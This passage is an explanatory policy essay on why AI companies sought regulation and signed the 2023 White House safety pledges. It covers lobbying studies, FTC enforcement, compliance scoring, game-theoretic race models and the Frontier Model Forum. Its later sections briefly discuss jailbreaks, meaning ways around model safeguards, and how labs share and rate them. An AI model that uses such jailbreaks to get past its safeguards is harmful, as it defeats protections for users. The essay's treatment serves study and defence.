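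A rule helps a company plan only if the company can tell before training a model whether the rule will apply. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a legal definition that made this possible. A computing threshold does, because developers already plan their computing carefully for financial reasons. Altman, however, had told the Senate that he preferred a threshold based on what a model could do. Under his approach, OpenAI might have spent $100 million on a model before learning that it needed a licence. His preference is hard to explain if predictability was OpenAI's main reason for wanting regulation.

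Clear rules can also help a company defend itself in a lawsuit. Without them, a court has to decide after the harm what a careful developer would have done, which was very unclear in 2023. A company that followed an official standard could point to it as evidence of care, though this would usually not be a complete defence. Developers also wanted to know how responsibility would be divided between them and the businesses that built on their models, as Altman's June answer on liability shows.

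Conflicting laws are another reason to want an early, uniform rule. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the European threshold but below the Californian one, so its developer can either run two sets of procedures or follow the stricter law everywhere. Other governments might have copied an early national rule, but American states could still have added their own requirements unless Congress pre-empted them.

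OpenAI made this argument openly in 2026. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wanted states to converge on common safeguards that Congress could later adopt, which he called "reverse federalism" (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He also asked for compatible international standards. By then OpenAI had several laws to follow. CIO Dive reported that the company had written its governance framework around the risks defined in California's law, and that Illinois was about to adopt much the same requirements and add outside audits. Few such laws existed in 2023, so Lehane's statement is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted in 2026 than of why it went to the Senate in 2023.

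### Microsoft and Google wanted different rules

Nine days after Altman's testimony, Microsoft published its own plan, *Governing AI* (2023), which divides duties among three layers: the applications people use, the models behind them and the data centres that run the models. Microsoft thought existing law would be enough for many applications, but it proposed licences and a new agency for highly capable foundation models. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported that Microsoft also wanted the government to license the data centres that train and run such models.

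Microsoft proposed that AI systems controlling power grids, water supplies or city traffic should have to run in licensed data centres and have "safety brakes", so that people could keep control in an emergency. It also borrowed banking's "know your customer" rule, which requires banks to verify their customers' identities and look for suspicious transactions. The developer of a powerful model would have to know which cloud service it was running on. For sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with a customer would have to know who that customer was. These requirements would have settled some questions about which company was responsible for what.

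Microsoft was in a good position to comply. It ran one of the largest cloud businesses, had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI and had reviewed roughly 600 sensitive uses of AI since 2019. It had also helped the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, develop the risk management framework that Microsoft recommended building on. A smaller cloud company might have found a data centre licence much harder to get. But Microsoft was also offering the government power over its cloud business, one of its most valuable, when it could have asked only for clear rules on models.

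Google made its proposal in June, in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency that had asked how to hold AI systems accountable. Google wanted a "hub-and-spoke approach", in which NIST would advise each sector's regulators, "rather than a 'Department of AI'" (quoted in Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*). It argued that AI would raise different issues in finance and health care, and that those industries' regulators already had the expertise (Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023)).

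Google's plan was close to IBM's. It was also close to Microsoft's on applications, but Google and Microsoft disagreed about rules for the general-purpose model itself. NIST mostly writes standards that companies are free to ignore, and the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* identified this lack of authority as the weakness of letting NIST set the rules. A bank regulator could stop a bank from using a Google model to approve loans, but under Google's plan no agency would clearly have had the power to stop Google from releasing the model.

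| | Microsoft, May 2023 | Google, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would oversee the most capable models? | A new agency | No single regulator; NIST would advise existing ones |
| Would developers need a licence? | Yes, for highly capable models | Google did not propose one |
| Who would oversee uses in banking or medicine? | Existing agencies and courts | Existing sector regulators |

Google's preference for existing agencies fits a remark in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that large technology companies have often turned existing regulation to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers. Google had years of experience with those agencies, while a new one would have been unpredictable. But OpenAI and Microsoft could also say they wanted predictability, and they asked for a new agency. The wish for clear rules explains why all three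 companies joined the debate, but not why they disagreed.

### How do companies influence AI policy?

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with people who had watched the companies at work. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Two interviewees were current or former congressional staffers, and the others worked mostly at universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Thirteen were American or at American institutions, and four were experts on the EU or Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

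| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | Examples that interviewees gave |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Promoting company safety policies as a model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and other lobbying |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Paying for research and providing computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details about training data |
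| Status | 7 | Officials' respect for engineers and well-known executives |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Of the ways companies influence policy, setting the agenda is the closest to defining frontier AI. An executive at an American think tank said in an interview that announcements such as the White House pledges and Anthropic's safety policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want their existing practices written into law, because they could avoid new compliance costs while competitors had to meet the same standard. The staffer also said that companies liked to argue over technical details, which they understood far better than officials did. A European researcher said that companies had tried to weaken the EU AI Act by raising its computing thresholds so that it covered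 fewer models. OpenAI's lobbying over the Act concerned the same category of general-purpose models.

Others said that companies wanted clear rules. An expert at a think tank listed "regulatory certainty" among the companies' incentives, and a researcher said that companies might pay for technical staff in government because badly designed regulation was bad for business. But these experts did not see clear rules as a main purpose of regulation. When the interviewers asked what AI regulation should achieve for the public, legal certainty came up in only one interview, while preventing harm came up in 15.

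Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more that industry influence would lead to weak rules, or none, than that it would keep out competitors, which came up in only three interviews. One economist said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and outsiders can describe what companies do more reliably than why they do it. The list of channels may also have prompted interviewees to mention some they would otherwise have left out. Still, the study supports the idea that companies spend much of their effort on deciding what the debate is about.

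### Can a call for better science delay a law?

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can change the law through safety research and testing, as they can through lobbying. They build on a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu made in 2003 when writing about file-sharing networks. A company can avoid a law by designing its technology to fall outside it, or it can try to change the law, mainly, in Wu's view, by lobbying.

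Yew and Judge's main example is evaluations, the tests of what a model can do and how safe it is. Companies describe evaluations as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs more safeguards, and they build voluntary policies on them. But they also call the science of evaluation "nascent", as OpenAI did in a 2023 reply to a government request for comments. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the young state of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge see a loop in which governments work on improving the tests, the improved tests make the companies' policies look more scientific, and governments can put off binding rules.

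The science of AI safety was young, and Altman could not give Senator Kennedy a list of tests with pass marks because nobody had agreed on one. Anderljung and colleagues also called some safety practices nascent, but they thought government would have to intervene to make companies comply, and wrote that uncertainty "should not impede immediate action". Immature science can therefore support either a voluntary policy or a law that regulators update as they learn. The companies' position is also harder to explain by a wish for certainty, because asking lawmakers to wait prolongs the period without settled rules.

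Developers of open models had as much reason as OpenAI to influence definitions, because the meaning of "open source" affected which rules applied to them. Yew and Judge found that Google asked the EU in 2021 to make clear that its AI law would not apply to open-source software, and the final Act exempts many free and open-source systems. This gave companies a reason to apply the label broadly. Meta called its Llama models open source, and several news outlets repeated the description, although critics disputed it.

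Yew and Judge say they are not claiming that safety techniques fail to protect people. They describe how a technique can help a company in a political debate, which can be true even if the company adopted it for safety. Their account is more useful for explaining how companies benefit from voluntary rules than for proving that companies chose them for that reason.

### Did officials need the companies' help?

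In 2023 a few companies had most of the practical experience in training frontier models. To set a threshold, officials had to know how much computing power the next models would need and which tests were feasible, and much of that information was secret. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is unavoidable and desirable for this reason. In their view, regulatory capture requires a policy that harms the public interest, so a company's help in writing a rule is not enough to show capture.

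Dickinson points out that relying on such help is risky because the companies with the expertise also have an interest in the result. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that the American government had let "industry-centered expertise" lead its approach to AI (AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*). Anderljung and colleagues named the same risk in their own white paper. They recommended institutions that could challenge private interests, and said governments should get detailed advice from universities and civil society before acting on any of the paper's proposals.

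Officials also had other sources of advice. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of similar length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and legal sources. The study found little sign that companies were gaining control of AI rules through public comments alone. But a count of citations leaves out what companies tell officials in private, and published sources would rarely contain the most useful facts about an unreleased model.

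People can also judge a definition on its merits, whether it comes from OpenAI or a university. A computing threshold is easy to check before training starts and leaves out small developers who could not afford to comply, but it becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Officials could also use such a threshold without letting companies choose the number. The EU used the same measure as the American executive order but set the threshold ten times lower.

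## What did the pledges bring in reputation and sales, and what did they cost?

A company could gain from signing the White House commitments even if no law followed and no competitor suffered. Customers might buy more from a company that looked responsible, and investors might value it more highly. Researchers might prefer to work there, and officials might be more willing to listen to it. But there is very little evidence from 2023 that the pledges had any of these effects.

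### Why OpenAI needed good publicity in July 2023

Eight days before the signing, Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records. Reuters called the investigation the strongest regulatory threat to the company so far. Hamilton's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (2023) reported that the FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law by scraping public data and publishing false information. The law firm Mintz (2023) told clients that the investigation could end in fines or a consent decree, a settlement that legally binds a company to change its conduct.

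OpenAI was also facing class actions over privacy and intellectual property, which several groups of plaintiffs had filed within about a month, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra. In early July the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued OpenAI and Meta for training models on their books without permission.

An appearance beside the president was therefore worth more to OpenAI than usual. But the investigation can't explain the pledges, because the companies had been negotiating with the White House since May, and six of them signed without facing an FTC investigation of this kind. OpenAI had also already been courting officials. The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies on Notice* (2023) dated the company's "global charm offensive" on AI policy to the months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

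The pledges did not address the plaintiffs' complaints. The law firm Kelley Drye noted in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* that the pledges seemed to include no promise about training data.

### What could customers, investors and others give?

Business customers could reward a company most directly. A bank is responsible for what its chatbot tells the public, so it might prefer a supplier that lets outsiders test its models. IBM's Christina Montgomery made this argument to the Senate, saying customers would "vote with their wallets". But this was IBM's own account of its customers, and no survey from 2023 seems to have asked businesses whether the pledges affected what they bought.

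Two facts suggest that the pledges did not increase sales much. The July pledges on testing and reporting did not cover models already on sale. The main suppliers also signed the same text on the same day, so the pledges gave customers no reason to choose one supplier over another. The pledges might still have made cautious businesses less nervous about AI in general, which would have benefited all the suppliers.

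The evidence on investors is no better. InvestorPlace's *Nvidia’s White House AI Safety Pledge Means Nothing for NVDA Stock Investors* is one commentator's opinion. Three years later, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to investors, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic evidently thought that reputation affected its value, but most companies would say the same, and the filing doesn't show that a pledge in 2023 had improved Anthropic's reputation.

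The evidence about recruits comes from one person. According to the website The State of AI, a researcher named Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and later said that the work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. Anthropic had done years of safety research by then, so its reputation may not have come from the pledges. Anthropic and OpenAI also made the same pledges in 2023, so the pledges alone would not have helped a researcher choose between them.

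Critics say safety helped Anthropic sell. The State of AI described the company's warnings about human extinction as "product differentiation", and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. These are interpretations of the company's behavior, not measurements of sales, and they concern its whole public image more than the White House pledges.

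The companies had a lot of public trust to gain. Most voters in the Axios poll still distrusted technology executives after the signing. Nobody seems to have asked the same question before it, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

The companies probably benefited most from officials, who brought them to the White House and praised them in public. But this goodwill did not extend to every part of the government. In September 2026, one day after technology leaders signed another self-regulatory accord at the White House, the FTC was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026).

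### Could share prices show what the pledges were worth?

Economists often measure the value of an announcement with an event study, which compares a company's share price with what the rest of the market would have predicted. No such study seems to exist for 21 July 2023. The usual calculation is

unexplained return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

where α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it follows the market. Researchers estimate both from the months before the event.

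Only four of the seven July signers had publicly traded shares: Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google, through its parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, whose whole business was AI, had no daily share price to study. The listed companies were also so large that a pledge would hardly affect their share prices. Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion and its shares typically move by 1.5% a day, or $30 billion, independently of the wider market. If the pledge were worth $1 billion, the shares would rise by 0.05%. Averaging over four such companies would reduce the random movement to about 0.75% at best, still fifteen times the effect of the pledge.

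The timing would also make it hard to measure how investors reacted to the pledges. Investors could have learned of the talks before the signing, and Microsoft and Alphabet published quarterly results two trading days after it.

Researchers can reduce such noise by combining many events. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) used 29 dates on which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek released models, and found that shares with a strong link to AI did better around those dates than shares with a weak one. The July pledges were a single event, so this method cannot be used on them. Even a clear rise in share prices would not have shown the companies' motive, because investors might have been pleased that the companies looked responsible or that a strict law had become less likely.

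### How can a voluntary promise become enforceable?

Some of the promised work cost money. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, said that letting red teams try to break the company's models and sharing their methods with other developers was "a pretty significant commitment", according to Claims Journal (2023). OpenAI and other leading developers were already paying for some of this work, so the pledges may have added more legal risk than expense for them.

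VentureBeat called the commitments "not enforceable", but Kelley Drye thought the FTC could enforce them and probably would. The law firm Reed Smith explains that a company deceives consumers under Section 5 of the FTC Act if it makes a material claim that is likely to mislead a reasonable person. A claim is material, roughly, if it could affect what someone buys or does. To act against a broken pledge, the FTC would have to show that the company made a promise, that its conduct didn't match, and that consumers would have cared.

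It would be easy to prove that the companies made a promise. Senior people from all seven affirmed the pledges at the White House, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also announced them on their own websites. A company could not excuse itself by saying the promise was voluntary. Kelley Drye pointed to the many cases the FTC had brought against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. American states have almost the same powers under their own consumer laws.

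Whether a company broke its promise depends on the wording. A company that promised outside testing for every major new model covered by the pledges would clearly break that promise if it released one that no outsider had tested. But a company that "commits generally" to empowering its trust and safety team could dismiss a third of the team and argue that the remaining staff had more authority than before. Kelley Drye noted that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" left "wiggle room" in the pledges.

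Vague wording doesn't protect a company completely. The FTC considers the overall impression a statement makes on an ordinary consumer, not how a contracts lawyer would read it, and it has brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies that were hard to understand. Most of its privacy cases ended in settlements, however, so courts have had fewer chances to rule on the limits of this approach. A company could also argue that few of its customers had heard of a promise it made to the president.

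The risk was most immediate for OpenAI. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC's July demand covered all of OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about what its products could do, and everything it had told people about their limits and risks. About a week later, OpenAI publicly made eight more promises.

Nonnecke pointed out that companies keeping the pledges would also create many records, by testing their models and reporting on them, that the FTC could use as evidence. She thought a law forcing companies to open their data and models to outsiders might fail in court on free speech grounds, as a Maryland law on online political advertisements had. By volunteering, the companies may have agreed to disclose things that the government could not have made them disclose. She also expected them to write the reports to make their systems look good.

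A vaguer promise is safer for a company, but it gives customers and officials less to rely on. It is also weaker evidence of good intentions, because a company without them would be more willing to make it. A company that wanted publicity at little risk would look for promises that sound specific but are hard to break. Several of the eight pledges fit that description, though negotiators who could not agree on details might have written the same text.

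No agency seems to have brought a case over a 2023 pledge, but in 2026 authorities used the same kind of law against AI companies' safety claims. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, alleging that the company had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe (Fortune, 2026). Eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and lied to adults (Levy, 2026).

In the same week, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The government had meanwhile been trying to limit enforcement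 that might slow AI down, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) observed that the FTC kept its power over deceptive claims. A company that signed in 2023 could not count on a friendlier administration to remove this risk.

### How well did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 indicators from the pledges and scored all 16 signatories on each one, making 480 decisions in total. They relied on the companies' own documents through the end of 2024, not on leaks or press reports. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship.

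The researchers scored the vaguest pledges fairly leniently. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They were stricter when a company only asserted that it had complied. Meta said it had met the pledge to share information by publishing documents about its models, but the researchers gave no credit under that pledge for information that was already public.

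The average company met a little over half of the indicators. Anthropic followed OpenAI with 80%, then Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. These six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. The highest score among the other companies was IBM's 53%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%.

Inflection scored 37% overall and zero for red-teaming, which Suleyman had called a significant commitment. These scores may be weak evidence of his intentions in 2023, because he and most of the staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024.

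### Did the companies do more where outsiders could see it?

If reputation was the main motive, companies should have done best on the promises that outsiders could check. The last column of the table averages Wang and colleagues' scores for only the six Forum members, which leaves out companies that hardly develop frontier models.

| Pledge | Can outsiders see whether a company keeps it? | All 16 companies | Six Forum members |
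|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | Yes | 92% | 100% |
| Public reports on models | Yes | 64% | 81% |
| Research on risks to society | Partly | 55% | 75% |
| Sharing information on dangers | Mostly not | 53% | 83% |
| Red-teaming | Only if the company reports it | 35% | 67% |
| Using AI for society's problems, and education | Yes | 35% | 50% |
| Bounties for reporting flaws | Yes | 34% | 75% |
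| Protecting model weights | Mostly not | 17% or 23% | 44% |

(The paper gives two averages for protecting weights because it scores Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in another.)

The highest and lowest scores fit the prediction, but the score for marking content was high partly because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which was still the best result for any pledge.

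The low score for protecting weights is harder to interpret, because the study could only credit what companies disclosed. A company could keep every promise but, for security reasons, publish evidence for only 20% of its work on protecting weights, compared with 80% of its public-facing work. It would then score 20% and 80%, the same as a company that cared only about appearances. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that companies might be complying without disclosing it, since only the pledge on public reports required them to publish anything. The score for information sharing could instead overstate compliance, because every company got one of the four available points for belonging to a government-backed consortium, whether or not it told the others anything useful.

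A fairer test looks only at promises that companies had good reason to keep publicly. A bounty for reporting flaws attracts nobody unless the company advertises it, yet half of the 16 companies scored zero on bounties, which surprised the researchers. Supporting education about AI would have been easy publicity, but no company got credit for helping citizens understand the technology. Companies mainly interested in their image should have done better on both.

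The strongest support for a commercial motive comes from the reports on models. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five published safety evaluations. Both would normally appear in public documents, so visibility alone does not explain the difference. Some companies may have withheld evaluations because publishing them would be dangerous, as the pledge allowed, but this is unlikely to explain all eleven cases. Fifteen companies also listed uses for which their models were unsuitable. Such lists do little to promote a model, but they can help a company defend itself against a later claim that it misled customers.

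About half of the companies also publicised how they were carrying out the commitments. Anthropic still keeps a public page for this, which it updated in July 2026. Wang and colleagues praised the page as an example to others, but thought some companies claimed too much. Salesforce, for instance, cited a bug bounty programme without saying that it covered AI systems.

An earlier review by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä in *MIT Technology Review*, which Wang and colleagues summarise, went beyond published documents. On the first anniversary of the pledges, she asked the seven original signers what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders, and public reports. Public reports are the most visible promise, so her findings also only partly fit the reputation theory.

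Neither review could establish what the companies would have done without the pledges. The July signers scored 69% on average and the September signers 45%, though both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges were closer to what the July signers were already doing. If they are right, the leading companies received much of the publicity for work they would have done anyway.

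## Could shared pledges keep rival labs from cutting corners on safety?

An AI lab that spends six months testing a new model may lose customers to a rival that spends one month. If every lab expects this, they may all test less than they would like, even if their leaders take the dangers seriously. The March 2023 letter warned of a race like this. A company in such a race might sign a safety pledge mainly to get its rivals to sign, but that only makes sense if the pledge could change what the rivals do.

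### Why a promise may not be enough

Suppose two labs each decide whether to be careful or careless. The numbers in the table below are invented. The first in each pair is what Lab A gets, and the second is what Lab B gets.

| Invented payoffs (A, B) | Lab B is careful | Lab B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A is careless | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both labs would rather get 3 each by being careful than 1 each by cutting corners. But A does better by cutting corners whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B is careful and 1 instead of 0 if B cuts corners. The same is true of B, so both cut corners and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

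A promise without a penalty leaves these payoffs unchanged. If both labs promise to be careful, each still gains 1 by breaking its word, and each knows this about the other. With a penalty of 2 for carelessness, a careless lab gets 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a careless one, so being careful is better in both cases. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, provided the lab expects to incur it. A lab with an even chance of escaping a penalty of 2 expects to lose only 1, which equals what it gains by cheating.

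Labs might also cut corners only because they fear that others will. In that case, being careless while a rival is careful might be worth 2 instead of 4. A lab that expects its rival to be careful would then prefer to be careful too, since that is worth 3. A lab that expects its rival to be careless would still prefer to be careless, which is worth 1 rather than 0. With these numbers, a lab should be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. A public signing that raised its estimate of that chance from 40% to 60% would be enough to change its choice, even with no penalty for breaking the pledge.

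### Two models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

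In the simplest version, the teams do not know how capable anyone is, including themselves. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But if it wins, which happens in one race out of n when there are n teams, the risk of disaster is higher by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

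s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams are less careful when they have more rivals or dislike them more. They are more careful when µ is high, because then skill matters more than taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

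| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities, a result that surprised the researchers. A leading team that can see its rivals sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it accepts an 80% risk of disaster. Sharing information might therefore backfire if it showed labs how close their competitors were. The White House commitments covered sharing information about dangers and ways around safeguards, which is less risky, but a report that a rival's model could help make a weapon would also reveal something about that rival's progress.

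The researchers suggested reducing enmity by building trust and merging projects. They also mentioned agreements that would let teams be safer than competition allows, but did not model them. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled such agreements in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). In their main example, two developers race through about 100 steps towards a large prize. A safe developer spends resources on safety at each step, while an unsafe one spends none and moves one and a half times as fast. If an unsafe winner causes a disaster, it loses everything it gained. The model follows a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whatever works best for others.

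At that speed, developers choose safety on their own if the risk of disaster from unsafe work is above about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off if everyone worked safely, but each is tempted to cut corners. Below 33%, taking the risk is better for the group in the model.

Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to be safe. The agreement holds only if both accept it, and a developer that refuses can take risks without punishment. If a developer accepts and then cheats, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A partner that punishes also sets itself back. In much of the middle range, the most successful developers made the promise, kept it, punished cheats and took risks against anyone who refused to promise. Some cheats survived when punishing set the punisher back a lot compared with how much it slowed the cheat.

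Han and colleagues preferred such agreements to punishing all unsafe work, which would also deter developers from taking risks that are worth taking in the model. But a disaster in the model harms only the developer that caused it. If it also harmed the public, a 30% risk would rarely be worth taking, and the argument against a general rule would be much weaker. The model also assumes that a developer can tell when its partner has cheated.

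### Responsible Care and the problem of sanctions

The American chemical industry had already tried voluntary commitments. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of health, safety and environmental codes. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalty for members that ignored the codes.

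Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the same public reports of toxic releases as Maxwell and colleagues. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, and members did not improve faster than non-members. Companies with poor records had the most to gain from the programme's reputation, and nobody made them improve in order to share it.

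The comparison only partly fits the White House commitments. The companies that signed in July 2023 were probably ahead of most developers on safety, and the White House had chosen which companies to invite. But every signer could claim the same credit, even though Wang and colleagues found that some had done far more than others. Nobody has compared signers with similar companies that stayed out, so it is unknown whether the pledges made any signer improve faster.

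The pledges carried no penalty of their own, and a lab tempted to hurry had little to fear from the FTC or bad publicity. The text set no minimum time for red-teaming, so a lab could cut its testing from six months to one without clearly breaking its pledge. In the invented table, the penalty for such carelessness would be close to 0.

Labs that only needed reassurance could have done without a penalty, but they would have needed a way to check that their rivals were being careful, and the pledges did not provide one. The licensing requirement Altman asked for in May would have been much better suited to restraining a race, because no leading developer could have opted out. A wish to restrain the race therefore explains the calls for regulation better than it explains the pledges, unless the companies saw the pledges as a first step.

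### How the Frontier Model Forum began

In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, published by OpenAI, that competition could push developers to invest too little in safety. They defined a collective action problem as one in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each "believes it is in their interest to defect" (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

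Askell and her co-authors thought developers were more likely to cooperate when they trusted each other and had a lot to gain together. Cooperation was also more likely when a developer would lose little if its rival didn't cooperate, and gain little by cheating a rival that did. They recommended joint safety research, more openness to oversight, rewards for high standards, and correcting the belief that a race was inevitable. They wrote this four years before the White House signing, when OpenAI had no chatbot to sell and no licensing bill to influence. The timing is good evidence that people at the company held this view sincerely, though three researchers do not speak for the executives who signed in 2023.

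The Frontier Model Forum put some of these ideas into practice. In the announcement that OpenAI and the other founders published in July 2023, they gave it four aims:

- to advance safety research and make independent, standardised tests of models possible
- to identify good practices and help the public understand the technology
- to share knowledge about risks with governments, academics, civil society and other companies
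- to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change, cancer and cyberattacks

None of these would limit what a member built or when it released a model.

Critics saw the Forum as a trade association with an interest in weak rules. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, suggested that it might be the first true AI lobby. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Confino that nobody who walks into a policymaker's office is an altruist, and that companies go there on behalf of their shareholders. But Fagan also thought it was up to lawmakers to resist undue influence.

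Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists five submissions to American officials between September 2024 and March 2026, along with testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Both lobbies and technical bodies advise governments, so the list does not show which of these the Forum is. The makeup of its governing board is better evidence of who is in charge. In 2025 the board had one employee from each of the six members, mostly from their policy or public affairs staff, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

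### What the Forum has done since 2023

In October 2023 the Forum appointed its first executive director, Chris Meserole, who had run an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, according to The Decoder. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founders had required members to develop and deploy frontier models at scale and to show a "strong commitment" to safety. By 2025 members had to show that they could either develop or deploy such models at scale, and that they had a documented track record on safety. The Forum had also dropped its aim of applying AI to society's problems and concentrated on severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

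In late 2023, the Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors created an AI Safety Fund, which came to $12 million. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant paid for a 322-question test of whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. The Forum's own revenue was about $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. These sums are far less than the cost of training a single frontier model, so cooperation on this scale cost the members very little.

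Sharing information took longer. The companies had promised it at the White House in July 2023, but Forum members did not sign an agreement on how to do it until March 2025. The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- flaws in models, including jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to break into a company and copy or alter a model
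- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with making weapons

The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had shared such information, including collections of jailbreaks, through an exchange designed to comply with antitrust law. It planned to try sharing with developers outside the Forum. It gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies shared or whether they held back anything important.

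The Frontier Model Forum's latest project is a method for rating jailbreaks, open for public comment until 21 December 2026. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that the score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. With a common scale, companies could deal with the worst jailbreaks first.

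A lab gives up little by telling a rival about a jailbreak, and each lab benefits when the others do the same. An accident at one company could also lead to public anger or strict laws that affect all of them. This kind of cooperation can last without penalties. Delaying a profitable model is much closer to the prisoner's dilemma, and the Forum has no rule requiring members to do it. Neither its founding announcement nor its 2025 report describes any penalty for a member whose safety work gets worse.

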